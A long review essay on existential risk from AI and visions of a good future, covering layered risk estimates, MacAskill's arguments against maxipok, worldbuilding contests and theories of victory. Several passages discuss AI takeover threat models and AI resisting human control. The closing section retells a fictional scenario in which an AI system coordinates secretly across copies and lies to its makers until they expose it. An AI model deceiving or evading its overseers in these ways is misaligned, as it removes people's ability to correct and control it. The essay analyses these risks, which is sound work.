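Humanity could instead ban the research, which the paper calls a cultural plateau. Governments would have to agree that the danger is real, give up large benefits, and trust their rivals to do the same. An accident might persuade them. Small accidents are likely but easy to dismiss, while one big enough to force a ban is much less likely. People would also have to blame AI itself, rather than an operator or a fixable bug. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars kill over a million people a year and nobody has banned them. None of the successful precedents for giving up a technology has lasted close to a thousand years.

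In the alignment story, powerful AI exists but does not aim to destroy us. It doesn't need to be benevolent, since an AI that only cared about abstract mathematics might leave people alone. But companies want AI workers that advance the companies' interests against other people's. Almost any goal also takes resources, which humans are using, and an AI may resist human attempts to control it. If a harmless system flew off into space, its developers would build another that they could exploit. Cappelen and colleagues also doubt that the main training method they discuss, in which people rate a model's answers, can solve the problem over the long run.

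In the remaining story, oversight, people reliably detect and disable any AI that plans to destroy them. Every oversight method depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and small risks add up. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of destruction within a thousand years is about 63%. Harms uses a similar calculation as an example of bad reasoning. Someone who assumes a 99% chance of surviving each year gets a 63% chance of doom within a century, without knowing anything about, say, 2093. People who had overseen powerful AI safely for 500 years would have good reason to think the yearly risk was lower than they first feared. But Cappelen and colleagues argue that the risk might not fall, because whenever systems seem safe, developers make them more powerful.

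They treat the four stories as layers of protection, any one of which is enough to prevent destruction. To find the probability of destruction, they multiply the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. The table shows their results for five imaginary people.

| Chance that the layer works if earlier ones fail | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
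|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist's numbers are unreasonable and conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5% or so. Even someone who puts the chance of a plateau of either kind at 80% needs to be 75% confident that alignment or oversight will succeed to get the risk down to 5%. Cutting the moderate optimist's probability of a technical plateau to 5%, in line with recent progress, nearly doubles their estimate of the risk, to 12%.

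Correlation between the layers hurts here, whereas correlation helped in Soares's case. If four independent layers each work half the time, all four fail only 6.25% of the time, but if they work or fail together, humanity is destroyed half the time. A world that failed to agree on a ban and failed at alignment probably won't excel at oversight, so the later layers' chances should be lower than if each were considered alone. One layer can also weaken another. In an example from the paper, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Nobody sees a disaster, so nobody bans the research, and a more powerful AI destroys humanity in 2040.

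The two framings are compatible. Most of Soares's conditions concern alignment and the organisations attempting it, which is only part of what Cappelen and colleagues consider. If his list is so demanding that alignment has no chance, the alignment fan's risk doubles to 43%, and humanity is still more likely than not to survive. A risk above 90% also requires thinking that a ban and oversight will almost certainly fail. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book identifies three open questions that the outcome depends on, and dividing the argument into more or fewer steps doesn't answer them. They are how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

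### No easy eutopia

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that even a future without catastrophe would probably miss most of the value it could have had. They call a future "eutopia", or near-best, if it has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future, and "mostly great" if it has at least half. They define a future as having half the value of the best one if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a coin flip between the best one and extinction.

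They argue from history that people often live through moral catastrophes without noticing. Most societies since the invention of farming have had some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment, and often even the victims did not see these as wrong. Today people make tens of billions of farm animals suffer every year, which may cancel out most or all of the gains in human welfare. The present is also deeply flawed according to many other moral views, for incompatible reasons. A socialist objects to extreme inequality, a religious conservative to the spread of atheism, and an opponent of abortion to more than 70 million abortions a year. If any of them is right, a large part of the world is failing to see a very serious wrong.

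A rich and free society could also make such mistakes. It might treat conscious digital minds as property, or give them so many votes that human values disappear. If friendship and knowledge turn out to matter, it might also err by filling the world with blissful beings who have neither.

A single mistake can remove most of a future's value if that value is the product of several factors rather than their sum. For example, suppose a future scores 0.9 out of 1 on each of happiness, freedom, diversity and use of resources, but only 0.05 on its treatment of digital minds. The average score is 0.73, but the product is only about 0.03. If the score for digital minds rose to 0.9, the product would rise to about 0.59.

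MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a case where the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each taking a random value between 0 and 1. The expected value is about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others reaches only 0.034, while one better than 99.9% of them reaches about 0.48.

These figures depend on the assumption that a factor can go very badly. If none could fall below 0.5, the expected value would be 0.24. Correlation also matters. If a society's wisdom set all five factors at the same level, anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected value would be 0.17. MacAskill and Moorhouse support multiplying the factors with the example of a person whose life is going very well except for chronic pain or severe depression. They suggest that this person's wellbeing may be closer to the median than to the best lives. That seems plausible, but a median life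 is far from worthless, so the example supports the claim that one flaw can cause a large loss of value, but not a nearly total one.

The opposing view is that abundance and freedom would already give us most of what matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people who live as they like, at peace, on a restored Earth, with minimal suffering among animals and digital minds. If this future falls far short of a mostly great one, then a gamble with a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction would be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people would find that absurd. MacAskill and Moorhouse feel the force of this intuition too, but reject it.

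Their argument depends largely on scale. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value keeps growing in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses well, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of what is possible. Common-sense utopia would be worth almost nothing by comparison. One can avoid this result by holding that the value humanity can add has a fairly low ceiling. But if good and bad things are counted separately, each with its own ceiling, one star system's worth of bad things among 10²² good ones could reduce a civilisation's value by more than half. Eutopia is easy to reach only if one subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this implausible, because a tiny change in the balance could then turn a vast future from no better than extinction into a near-best one.

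Anyone unsure which theory of value is right has to combine them, and the answer can depend on how they do it. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 of the best feasible future under two theories with a ceiling on value, and 0.0001 under a theory without one. With equal confidence in each theory, the average is 0.53, just enough to count as mostly great. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this method because it sets the best feasible future at 1 under every theory. When astronomers discovered in the 1920s that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought, anyone using the method would have had to give the theory without a ceiling a billionth of its former weight. This is a good objection to the averaging, but it doesn't show that value grows without limit. A reader who is sure that common-sense utopia would be a very good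 result can reasonably count that as evidence against the theories that make it nearly worthless.

Success can be likely even when there are few ways to achieve it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers aimed at flight. People in the future might likewise work out what is best and aim at it. The same objection defeats arguments that simply count possible AI goals.

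### Agreement on disasters, and the use of a positive counterpart

The literature could be lopsided toward disasters even if good and bad futures were equally likely, because people agree more readily on disasters than on ideals. Greaves notes that some people doubt that human extinction would be very bad, for instance because they strongly prioritize preventing suffering. She expects that even they would regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe. People agree much less about what to do with the rest of the universe. Some environmentalists would want most of it left as a nature reserve, while people who value additional flourishing lives would see that as an enormous waste. A writer can therefore appeal to both groups by discussing how to prevent a world dictatorship, but will lose one of them by describing the ideal use of distant galaxies.

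It is less clear whether the opposite notion, an existential eucatastrophe, is useful in practice. Greaves lists the origin of life, the evolution of intelligence and the industrial revolution as past candidates. Future ones might include settling space or developing friendly advanced AI.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that preparing the world for whatever obstacles may come increases existential hope. Greaves doubts this. If the obstacles are further dangers of catastrophe, preparing for them is just an indirect way to reduce existential risk, and calling it existential hope adds little.

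The concept of a eucatastrophe is more useful when the loss would come from something that never happens. Founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet, for example, might be a eucatastrophe. If humanity never built such a settlement, most of the possible value would be lost, but there might be no moment that anyone could call a catastrophe. The future that MacAskill and Moorhouse fear, which stays pleasant but falls far short of its potential, could fail in this way. People who look only for catastrophes to prevent might miss this kind of failure. The concept's practical value depends on whether people can make any plausible eucatastrophes more likely, and at what cost, which Greaves leaves open.

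## The case for preventing catastrophe first

Someone who accepts that most futures fall far short of the best can still argue for addressing that problem later. On this view, the urgent task is to get through the next century or so without an existential catastrophe. Later generations can then work out what a good future is and how to reach it.

Bostrom's rule for this strategy, maxipok, is that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue against the rule in *Beyond Existential Risk* and trace it to Bostrom's earlier argument that utilitarians who count everyone who will ever live should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

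Toby Ord makes a similar case in *The Precipice* (2020), arguing that humanity has gained the power to destroy itself before gaining the wisdom to use that power safely. He proposes that humanity first reach existential security, then take a long time to reflect on what it wants, and only then pursue its potential. *What is existential security* quotes him comparing the first stage to firefighting, where people have to put out the latest fire and also change norms and institutions so that fire never again poses a serious threat.

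If Ord is right that preventing catastrophe should come first, a shortage of positive scenarios does little harm now, because later, wiser people can supply them. MacAskill once took this view. In an interview reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), he says of the question of where society should ultimately go that "the key thing is to punt it".

### Why security has to last

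Surviving a dangerous decade is not enough, because even a small risk adds up if it never goes away. As in Harms's example, a constant risk of 1% a year adds up to a 63% chance of catastrophe within a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The total depends heavily on how fast the yearly risk falls:

| Yearly risk, starting at 1% | Catastrophe within 100 years | Catastrophe within 1,000 years | Catastrophe ever |
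|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | certain |
| Falls by a hundredth of itself each year | 47% | 63% | 63% |
| Falls by a tenth of itself each year | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

In the second row the risk never stops falling, but catastrophe is still more likely than not.

Ord does the same calculation with centuries. If the risk stayed at 1% a century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, which is only 5% of the time it has already survived. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. A constant risk would also allow a long future if it were small enough. *What is existential security* gives the example of one in 100 trillion a year, which adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

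Ord thinks a constant amount of effort might keep the risk falling, because an institution that manages risks well protects later centuries too. The number of dangerous technologies left to invent may also be limited.

If he is wrong about this, preventing a catastrophe now achieves much less. A summary of David Thorstad's paper *High Risk, Low Reward* explains that high risk in later centuries makes reducing it in this one less valuable. For example, if every century carries a 20% risk, humanity survives four more centuries on average. Eliminating only this century's risk raises that to five. Cutting the risk to 1% in every century raises it to 99.

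The strategy therefore needs one positive scenario that explains how the risk would fall and what would keep it low, even if it doesn't need a picture of the ideal society.

### From a threat model to a project

Once people have a threat model, they can look for the link that is easiest to break and fund a barrier there.

In an engineered pandemic, a small group might make and release a pathogen that infects nearly everyone. Stopping the group from making it would require finding every laboratory that could do so, including hidden ones. Blocking its spread is easier, because an airborne pathogen has to travel through the air between people, whoever made it. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought published as a supplement to its essays by MacAskill, lists several barriers that a single company, foundation or country could fund. These include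 stockpiles of protective equipment, bunkers, and far-UVC lighting, which disinfects the air with ultraviolet light.

In a typical pathway to an AI takeover, a company trains a system that ends up with goals nobody intended. Some staff notice warning signs, but managers afraid of falling behind release the system anyway, and it gains so much power that nobody can shut it down. Alignment research helps guard against the unintended goals, and a company can fund it without anyone else's agreement. The release may be easier to prevent, because it depends on outsiders not knowing what the staff know. Hutchinson (2026) points out in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* that good whistleblower provisions at AI companies would help people learn of many of the largest risks in time.

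An engineer can work on any of these barriers without having a view of the ideal society. She can also find out fairly soon whether the lamps reduce infections or whether employees use the whistleblower scheme.

### When maxipok gives the wrong answer

A barrier can also make the future worse. MacAskill and Assadi imagine that terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone, and that a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. The same government would permanently reduce cultural diversity and increase authoritarian control, lowering the value of civilisation at all future times by 5%. Someone who follows maxipok has to support this government. But if the future without it would be worth 100 provided civilisation survives, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it.

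Their paper separates the two effects of an action with a formula:

Change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. The subscript x stands for taking the action, and b for the baseline of doing nothing useful. In the example, the gain from greater safety is the first term, 0.01 × 100 = 1. The loss from a worse future is the second, 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The world government would be worth having only if it reduced the risk by more than 5 percentage points.

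MacAskill and Assadi use the name Dichotomy for the assumption that every likely future is either close to worthless or close to some very high value. If this is true, the only way to improve the future is to make the high-value futures more likely. Bostrom relied on something like it when he wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

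One argument for Dichotomy is that any decent civilisation will eventually converge on the best way to live. As people get richer, further luxuries add less and less to their lives, so even people who care only a little about doing good might spend most of their wealth on it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that people could sincerely spend it on the wrong things, such as building ever more temples to their god. An immortal dictator could also learn what is good and not care, or refuse to listen to moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

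Another argument for Dichotomy is that the best use of resources may be over a thousand times better than almost any other likely use, so a future without it would be nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this claim, but they think Dichotomy would fail even if the claim were true, because different groups could divide up the resources. If people who use them in the best way control 30% of the galaxies, the future gets about 30% of its possible value, and that share could just as well be 10% or 60%.

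A commenter on the forum version of *Against Maxipok*, a shorter presentation of the argument, answers that the results of a division among a vast number of groups would average out. Most futures with survivors would then be about equally good, and the priority would be to avoid extinction before the division. This seems right if the groups' values are independent, but they might not be if a few countries or companies lead the settlement of space.

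A different commenter thinks the paper argues against too strong a claim, since Bostrom called maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb. A rule of thumb can be occasionally wrong and still be worth using until someone offers a better one. The commenter suggests a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most of the predictable ways to lock in a worse future would leave less than 10% of the value that was otherwise possible. Those outcomes would then count as existential catastrophes, which someone following maxipok would already be trying to prevent. The disagreement with MacAskill and Assadi would shrink to the milder cases, such as the 5% loss in their example.

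### Survival times flourishing

To argue for looking beyond survival, MacAskill uses a simple model in which the expected value of the future is roughly S × F, where S is the probability of surviving this century and F is the expected value of the future if we survive, as a share of the best feasible future. Forethought counts the world as having survived if nothing has happened by 2100 that practically guarantees a future of almost no value.

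MacAskill uses 80% for S and 10% for F, which he says are close to his own views.

| | S | F | S × F | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | |
| Perfect survival | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Perfect flourishing | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Perfect flourishing adds 36 times as much value as perfect survival, and MacAskill gives the same three figures. On these numbers, raising flourishing (F) from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

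The ratio is the odds of surviving divided by the odds for F, or [S/(1 − S)] ÷ [F/(1 − F)]. Here that is 4 ÷ (1/9) = 36. The formula also reproduces the range that Forethought considers reasonable, from 1.9 (if S is 65% and F is 50%) to 9,801 (if S is 99% and F is 1%). For that last case, Forethought's table shows the gains from closing all of each gap instead of the intended 1%, so both gains are a hundred times too large, but their ratio is correct.

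Forethought also compares raising S and F by one percentage point each. By this measure, improving F is only 8 times as valuable as improving S, because one percentage point closes a larger share of the gap in S than of the gap in F.

The result depends equally on S and F. Soares puts the chance of ruin above 90%, which would reverse the conclusion. If S is 5% and F is 10%, for example, perfect survival is worth about twice as much as perfect flourishing. MacAskill accepts this in a comment on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, where he says his argument only works if the risk is below 90% and gets much weaker as the risk rises. The 10% figure for F rests on the claim in "No Easy Eutopia" that even a pleasant future would probably miss most of the possible value. If a reader rejects that claim and puts F at 90%, survival has more than twice the scale of flourishing, even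 with S at 80%.

Forethought has another reason to think work on survival achieves less than it seems to. A world that needs saving is probably badly run in other ways. For example, if the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and an F of 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and an F of 1%, the average risk is 20% and the average F is 10%. But somebody who prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened has a 95% chance of living in the badly run world. The future they saved has an expected value of only 1.9%, about a fifth of what the averages suggest.

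### How hard it is to improve a surviving future

The model shows how much could be gained, but not how hard the gains are to achieve. Suppose a programme cuts the risk of catastrophe by 1%, from 20% to 19.8%. A rival programme could match this by raising F from 10% to 10.025%. Even for so small an increase, its backers would need to know which action would produce it, and people disagree about whether anyone can predictably improve the distant future in this way.

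Forethought thinks that if its case fails, the reason is probably that these problems are too hard to make progress on. A foundation can buy protective equipment on its own, but decisions about the rights of AI systems or the ownership of space need laws and often treaties. Some people will oppose those laws out of self-interest. Other issues will arise only after AI becomes far more capable, so early work on them may be irrelevant. New fields may also take so long to build that superintelligence arrives first.

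On the other side, Forethought says that ten years ago funders could do very little that was useful about AI takeover or engineered pathogens either. Research, scientific progress and new organisations changed that. Forethought also guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival, so the best opportunities may still be available. It expects flourishing to remain more neglected because people badly want to stay alive. At the US government's value of about $10 million per life, Americans would be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. But Forethought acknowledges that it may be much easier to tell people about a danger they already want to avoid than to make them care about distant galaxies.

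Survival is also easier to agree on. One commenter on *Against Maxipok* points out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. MacAskill does not want anyone to commit to a particular vision of the ideal future, but even "better values" or "wiser institutions" are more contentious than not dying in a pandemic.

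In practice the choice is often less stark. The forum post *jackva's quick takes* argues that few projects predictably favour one goal over the other. Hutchinson similarly argues that pausing AI development would give people more time to prepare for both extinction and tyranny. The two goals compete more directly when a project addresses only one of them, as protective equipment does.

### What can wait

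The most natural argument for putting survival first is that extinction is irreversible, whereas a mediocre society might improve. This is a good argument, but F already accounts for it, because F is an expected value that includes the chance of later improvement. If a surviving society has an even chance of staying at 5% of the best feasible future or reforming to reach 95%, then F is 50%. With S at 80%, the ratio falls from 36 to 4.

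Hutchinson also argues for concentrating on extinction because most attempts to change the distant future stop having an effect within centuries or even years, while preventing extinction has an effect for as long as humanity would otherwise have been gone. She now gives other risks somewhat more weight than she used to, partly because alignment looks more promising than some people expected, but she still doubts that extreme concentration of power is comparable in importance to AI takeover.

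MacAskill replied in the comments that AI takeover is mostly not a risk of extinction in this sense. He thinks humans would probably survive it, and AI would settle the stars whether or not they did. He also thinks that if a pandemic killed everyone, another intelligent species would probably evolve while the Earth was still habitable. He estimates a less than 1% chance that something by 2100 stops life from Earth ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance that something meaningfully changes the long-term value of its civilisation. These are personal estimates, and the second includes changes that nobody could have predicted, so it overstates the opportunity to do good. His reply also does little to weaken the case for maxipok, because a takeover that wasted the future would be an existential catastrophe even if humans survived.

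He also reported a survey from a summit on existential security in February 2026. Respondents ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power as the top priority, followed by misaligned AI, with biological risks fifth. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warns of selection bias.

A greater difficulty for Ord's sequence is that some decisions may be settled permanently before the world is secure. While people are trying to prevent a takeover, companies will choose the values of very capable AI systems, and governments may write the first laws on digital minds. If those choices become permanent, the wiser people who were supposed to make them will no longer be able to.

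Lukas Gloor, in an article that MichaelA quotes, makes a similar objection on behalf of people who care most about preventing suffering. He disputes the argument that they should help humanity survive because careful descendants can always decide against a future with too much suffering. Gloor answers that if such careful people are in charge, most of the bad futures have already been avoided. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where events unexpectedly pass a point of no return and compassionate people lose control, and he thinks we can probably do more to prevent those cases now than later.

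## The case for describing a good future and the route to it

If some choices about AI could become permanent before the world is secure, the people making them need some idea of what future they want. Avoiding catastrophe is too broad a goal to guide them. It rules out extinction and permanent dictatorship, but it is compatible with a world that has banned advanced AI, one policed by a single AI system, and one where thousands of firms sell AI as cheaply as electricity. An official drafting a law on who may own AI chips would write a different law for each.

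Groups that all want to prevent catastrophe can also undermine each other. Suppose one campaigns to close the largest data centres, while another wants to use them to run AI systems that design vaccines and find security flaws before attackers do. Both start from a reasonable threat model, but they may not notice the conflict until they write down the worlds they want. Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, makes this argument and compares the problem to chess. New players, who often fall into opening traps, can learn an opening system instead of memorising every trap. An opening system is an arrangement of pieces that they can build without thinking much about the opponent's moves.

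The comparison with chess is generous, because players have tested their openings in countless games and nobody has been through the arrival of superintelligence. A more modest advantage of a stated goal is that other people can check it. They can point out a missing step, or show that two things the author wants are incompatible. Astral Codex Ten reports a similar reason for publishing *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A. Kokotajlo wants it to be a "floor", so that when a politician proposes a retraining programme or a ban on data centres, voters can ask where the politician thinks things will end up, and whether that is as good as Plan A.

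### What technology could do

The best-known hopeful account of AI from inside the industry is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. It describes what the world might look like "if everything goes right". Amodei goes into a lot of detail because he thinks a concrete vision advances discussion more than a hedged one, though he accepts that most of the details may turn out to be wrong. His main prediction, which the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) quotes, is a "compressed 21st century", in which powerful AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

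In the essay, Amodei explains why he usually talks about AI's risks rather than its benefits. He thinks the risks are the only obstacle to a fundamentally positive future. He expects market forces to deliver many of the benefits anyway, but thinks people's choices have much more effect on the risks. He also worries that an AI company praising AI will sound like a propagandist.

If Amodei is right about the market, a list of benefits is a poor guide to what to work on, because it describes what will happen if nothing goes wrong. He covered the dangers on the way in a separate essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls it a sequel that he wrote to jar people and provoke a public debate. The essay recalls a film scene in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying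 itself. Amodei wishes we had the aliens' answer.

### Building a world for 2045

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute tried to get people to supply such an answer by offering $100,000 in prizes for imagined worlds that were plausible and aspirational, according to the launch announcement, *FLI launches worldbuilding contest with USD100,000 in prizes*. In worldbuilding, novelists construct a detailed and coherent setting for a story. The entrants applied this method to the real world and did not have to describe the most probable future.

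The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page sets out the ground rules. The year is 2045, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) has existed for at least five years. The United States, the European Union and China have kept a steady but uneasy balance of power, and there have been no major wars or other global catastrophes. Each team had to supply a timeline with at least two events for every year from 2022 to 2045. Teams also wrote day-in-the-life stories, made an original creative work and answered questions about how their world functioned, according to *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. Some CSER researchers belonged to a team that won second prize.

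That team's world, Core Central, relies on one centralised AGI as its system of government and eventually moves beyond nation states. The institute's podcast *Imagine a World* praises its realistic messiness but asks whether the arrangement could work. Another episode, *Imagine: What if AI-enabled life extension allowed some people to live forever?*, discusses a world where AI creators agree on an inspection process that exposes dangers before anyone releases a system. The institute interviewed the teams behind eight winning worlds but did not endorse any of those worlds.

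The timeline is the most useful part of the format, because a team that says the world avoided a war over AI also has to say what happened in 2031. But the organisers assume that the hardest part goes well. Under their rules, AGI arrives by 2040 without a catastrophe and no great power uses it to defeat the others, and each team has to explain how. Someone choosing what to work on needs to know why rival developers would accept inspections, and what would happen if one refused.

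Later projects use nearer dates or include failures. The Future of Life Institute's backcasting course with the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, looks ahead only to 2035. *Tomorrow's AI*, a Future of Life Institute website, has 13 scenarios, some of which go badly. Foresight's *AI Pathways* describes two futures. According to the post announcing it, each comes with a timeline and a discussion of trade-offs. In one, people develop powerful AI tools that they can control and that don't replace them. In the other, they focus on decentralised technologies that help people defend themselves.

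### Four visions of life after AGI

The more theoretical writers leave out the timeline and ask what could make a good future stable. The 2026 survey of post-AGI visions groups their ideas into five clusters. In one, which includes MacAskill's viatopia, the goal is a good intermediate state. The other four give different reasons why the powerful would not simply take everything.

If AI makes the world many times richer, fighting over a larger share is no longer worth the risk. Suppose a country can either keep half of the world's wealth or fight for all of it, with a 60% chance of winning and nothing if it loses. If it values every bit of wealth equally, it fights, because fighting gets it 60% of the wealth on average. But if half of the wealth already gives it 80% of the benefit of owning everything, it keeps the peace. AI agents could also find and negotiate deals that would take people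 too long to arrange today.

The vision therefore assumes that people value additional wealth less as they get richer, and that they care more about how much they have than about having more than their rivals. Status doesn't work like this, since only one country can be the most powerful. The vision also requires defence to be cheaper than attack. Its main gap is the period just before abundance arrives, when everyone can see that the current distribution of power may become permanent and has a reason to compete for more power while they still can.

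Liberal pluralists rely on rights instead. They think nobody should impose their values on others, not even a superintelligence that is confident it has found the correct ones. Communities would live in very different ways, much as in Nozick's framework, and the right to leave would protect their members. This assumes people can actually leave, even when whoever wants to keep them is vastly more powerful.

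It also requires an enforcer that can overrule any community that traps its members, and nobody can have the right to leave that enforcer's jurisdiction. Its powers would probably have to grow, because a community could create digital minds that never want to leave, however badly their lives go, and the only way to prevent this is to regulate what kinds of minds people may create. The survey finds no good account of who the enforcer would be, or of how such an institution would restrain a far more capable AI.

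A more pessimistic vision is a bargain with our AI successors. Humans would accept a limited part of the universe and flourish there, and AI systems would have the rest. With billions of galaxies in reach, a small share could still be enormous. The AI systems would need a reason to agree, and to keep their word once they no longer have to. Humans have some leverage while they can still refuse to release a system, and an AI might want a reputation for honouring its deals with weaker parties. But people can't trust an AI's promise unless they can read its intentions. If they could read them that well, they could probably build an AI that shared their values and wouldn't need the bargain.

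In the remaining vision, AI works out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, then helps bring it about. Yudkowsky's version, coherent extrapolated volition, combines these wishes across all of humanity. It acts only where they strongly agree, is quicker to veto things people would regret, and is supposed to stop visibly if it finds no agreement. In a decentralised version, each person has an AI representative that bargains with everybody else's.

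Both versions assume that the AI can extend people's preferences without distorting them. This would be hard to check, because only wiser versions of ourselves could confirm the answer. Somebody also has to decide at the start whether animals and digital minds count. The decentralised version also risks preserving mistakes that everyone shares. If a whole society sees nothing wrong with slavery, a representative that stays close to its owner's present values will act on that view.

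People who disagree about these visions often disagree about a more factual question, which is whether attack will be easier than defence. Those who expect attack to be much easier will accept more concentrated power, because a world with many independent powers looks too dangerous to them, while those who expect defence to win will find pluralism safer. Progress on that question could settle more of the disagreement than another description of utopia would. People who can't choose between the visions can still work on tools for negotiation and forecasting, which would help with nearly all of them.

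Like most of the visions in the survey, these four don't explain how to get from the present to the futures they describe. Companies will be automating AI research before anyone has finished the tools for large-scale bargaining, and a pluralist constitution is of little use if one company can already overrule everyone else by the time delegates meet to write it.

### Theories of victory

Convergence Analysis asks strategists to supply this missing part. It borrows the term "theory of victory" from military planning, where it means a description of victory and a broad strategy for achieving it. For AI, victory means existential security, a narrower aim than a flourishing society.

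Convergence Analysis wants an end state that can be expected to last for hundreds or thousands of years and that keeps humanity's options open. The strategy has to be plausible, which rules out persuading every AI company to stop voluntarily tomorrow, and it has to include actions somebody can take, which rules out hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier. The theory of change should also work under different conditions, so it will probably be a set of conditional plans, with one strategy if AI advances quickly and another if it advances slowly. Nuclear deterrence doesn't meet this last requirement because it works only while leaders behave rationally, even though no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

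Convergence Analysis examines three candidates.

Under a **moratorium**, governments would agree to stop developing AI beyond some threshold, and inspectors would control access to the computing power needed to cross it. Humanity could lift the ban once it knew how to proceed safely. Until the danger passed, every country capable of building such AI would have to take part. Nuclear weapons should have been easier to control than AI, because they have one destructive use and only a well-resourced state can build them. AI could also cure diseases and enrich whoever has it, and a thief can copy a trained model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a full treaty. It acknowledges that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections could leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets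 would bear costs, but argues that a race would be worse.

**An AI Leviathan** is a well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that enforces the ban. The first country to develop such a system could impose it on everyone else, or several could build it together. Shortly after Hiroshima, Bertrand Russell similarly proposed that the United States use its temporary monopoly on the bomb to insist on disarmament elsewhere, through "one or two wars" if necessary. A Leviathan would solve enforcement, but only if its builders had already learned to control very powerful AI. If they made a mistake, it might be impossible to correct. Keeping humans in charge would make mistakes easier to correct, but a malicious or foolish person could then seize control of the system.

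Convergence Analysis says a Leviathan isn't worth building if the chance that its goals are bad exceeds the chance that an ordinary moratorium would succeed. But if failure is equally bad in both cases, people should compare the two chances of success. Suppose there is a 40% chance of bad goals and a 30% chance that a moratorium would work. By Convergence Analysis's rule, the Leviathan isn't worth building, even though its 60% chance of success is twice the moratorium's. Failure might well be worse with a Leviathan, though, because its builders would have deliberately given it power over everyone.

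**Defensive acceleration.** Governments pay for technologies that protect people, such as better cybersecurity and defences against pandemics, and discourage or ban those that mainly help attackers, so that defence stays permanently ahead. Vitalik Buterin, founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, named the idea. This is the easiest of the three strategies to start because a government can begin without a treaty. But profit-seeking companies won't reliably choose defensive products, and it is often unclear in advance whether a technology will help defenders or attackers. If defence can only stay ahead when every country slows its offensive work, this strategy has the same coordination problem as a moratorium. Convergence Analysis suspects that defensive acceleration would work better alongside another strategy than alone.

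### A slowdown, step by step

These strategies are still outlines. The hopeful ending of *AI 2027* shows what someone has to invent to turn one into a sequence of events. It begins in autumn 2027, after a whistleblower reveals that Agent-4, the most advanced system at the fictional company OpenBrain, may be working against its makers. A committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to slow down.

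OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 have been coordinating, so they have to send each other messages in English. It brings in several dozen outside experts, who isolate copies from different weeks and ask each about its past research. The copies' lies contradict one another. The company shuts Agent-4 down and trains a replacement, Safer-1, that reasons in readable English. Safer-1 still has goals that nobody intended, but people can see when it is plotting. It speeds up AI research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

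As a result, OpenBrain loses its lead over its Chinese rival. To compensate, the president uses emergency powers to transfer other American companies' chips to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. A committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials now controls the most powerful technology in the world. By December 2027, China is considering war, and diplomats are considering a joint pause, a merged international project and an inspection agency.

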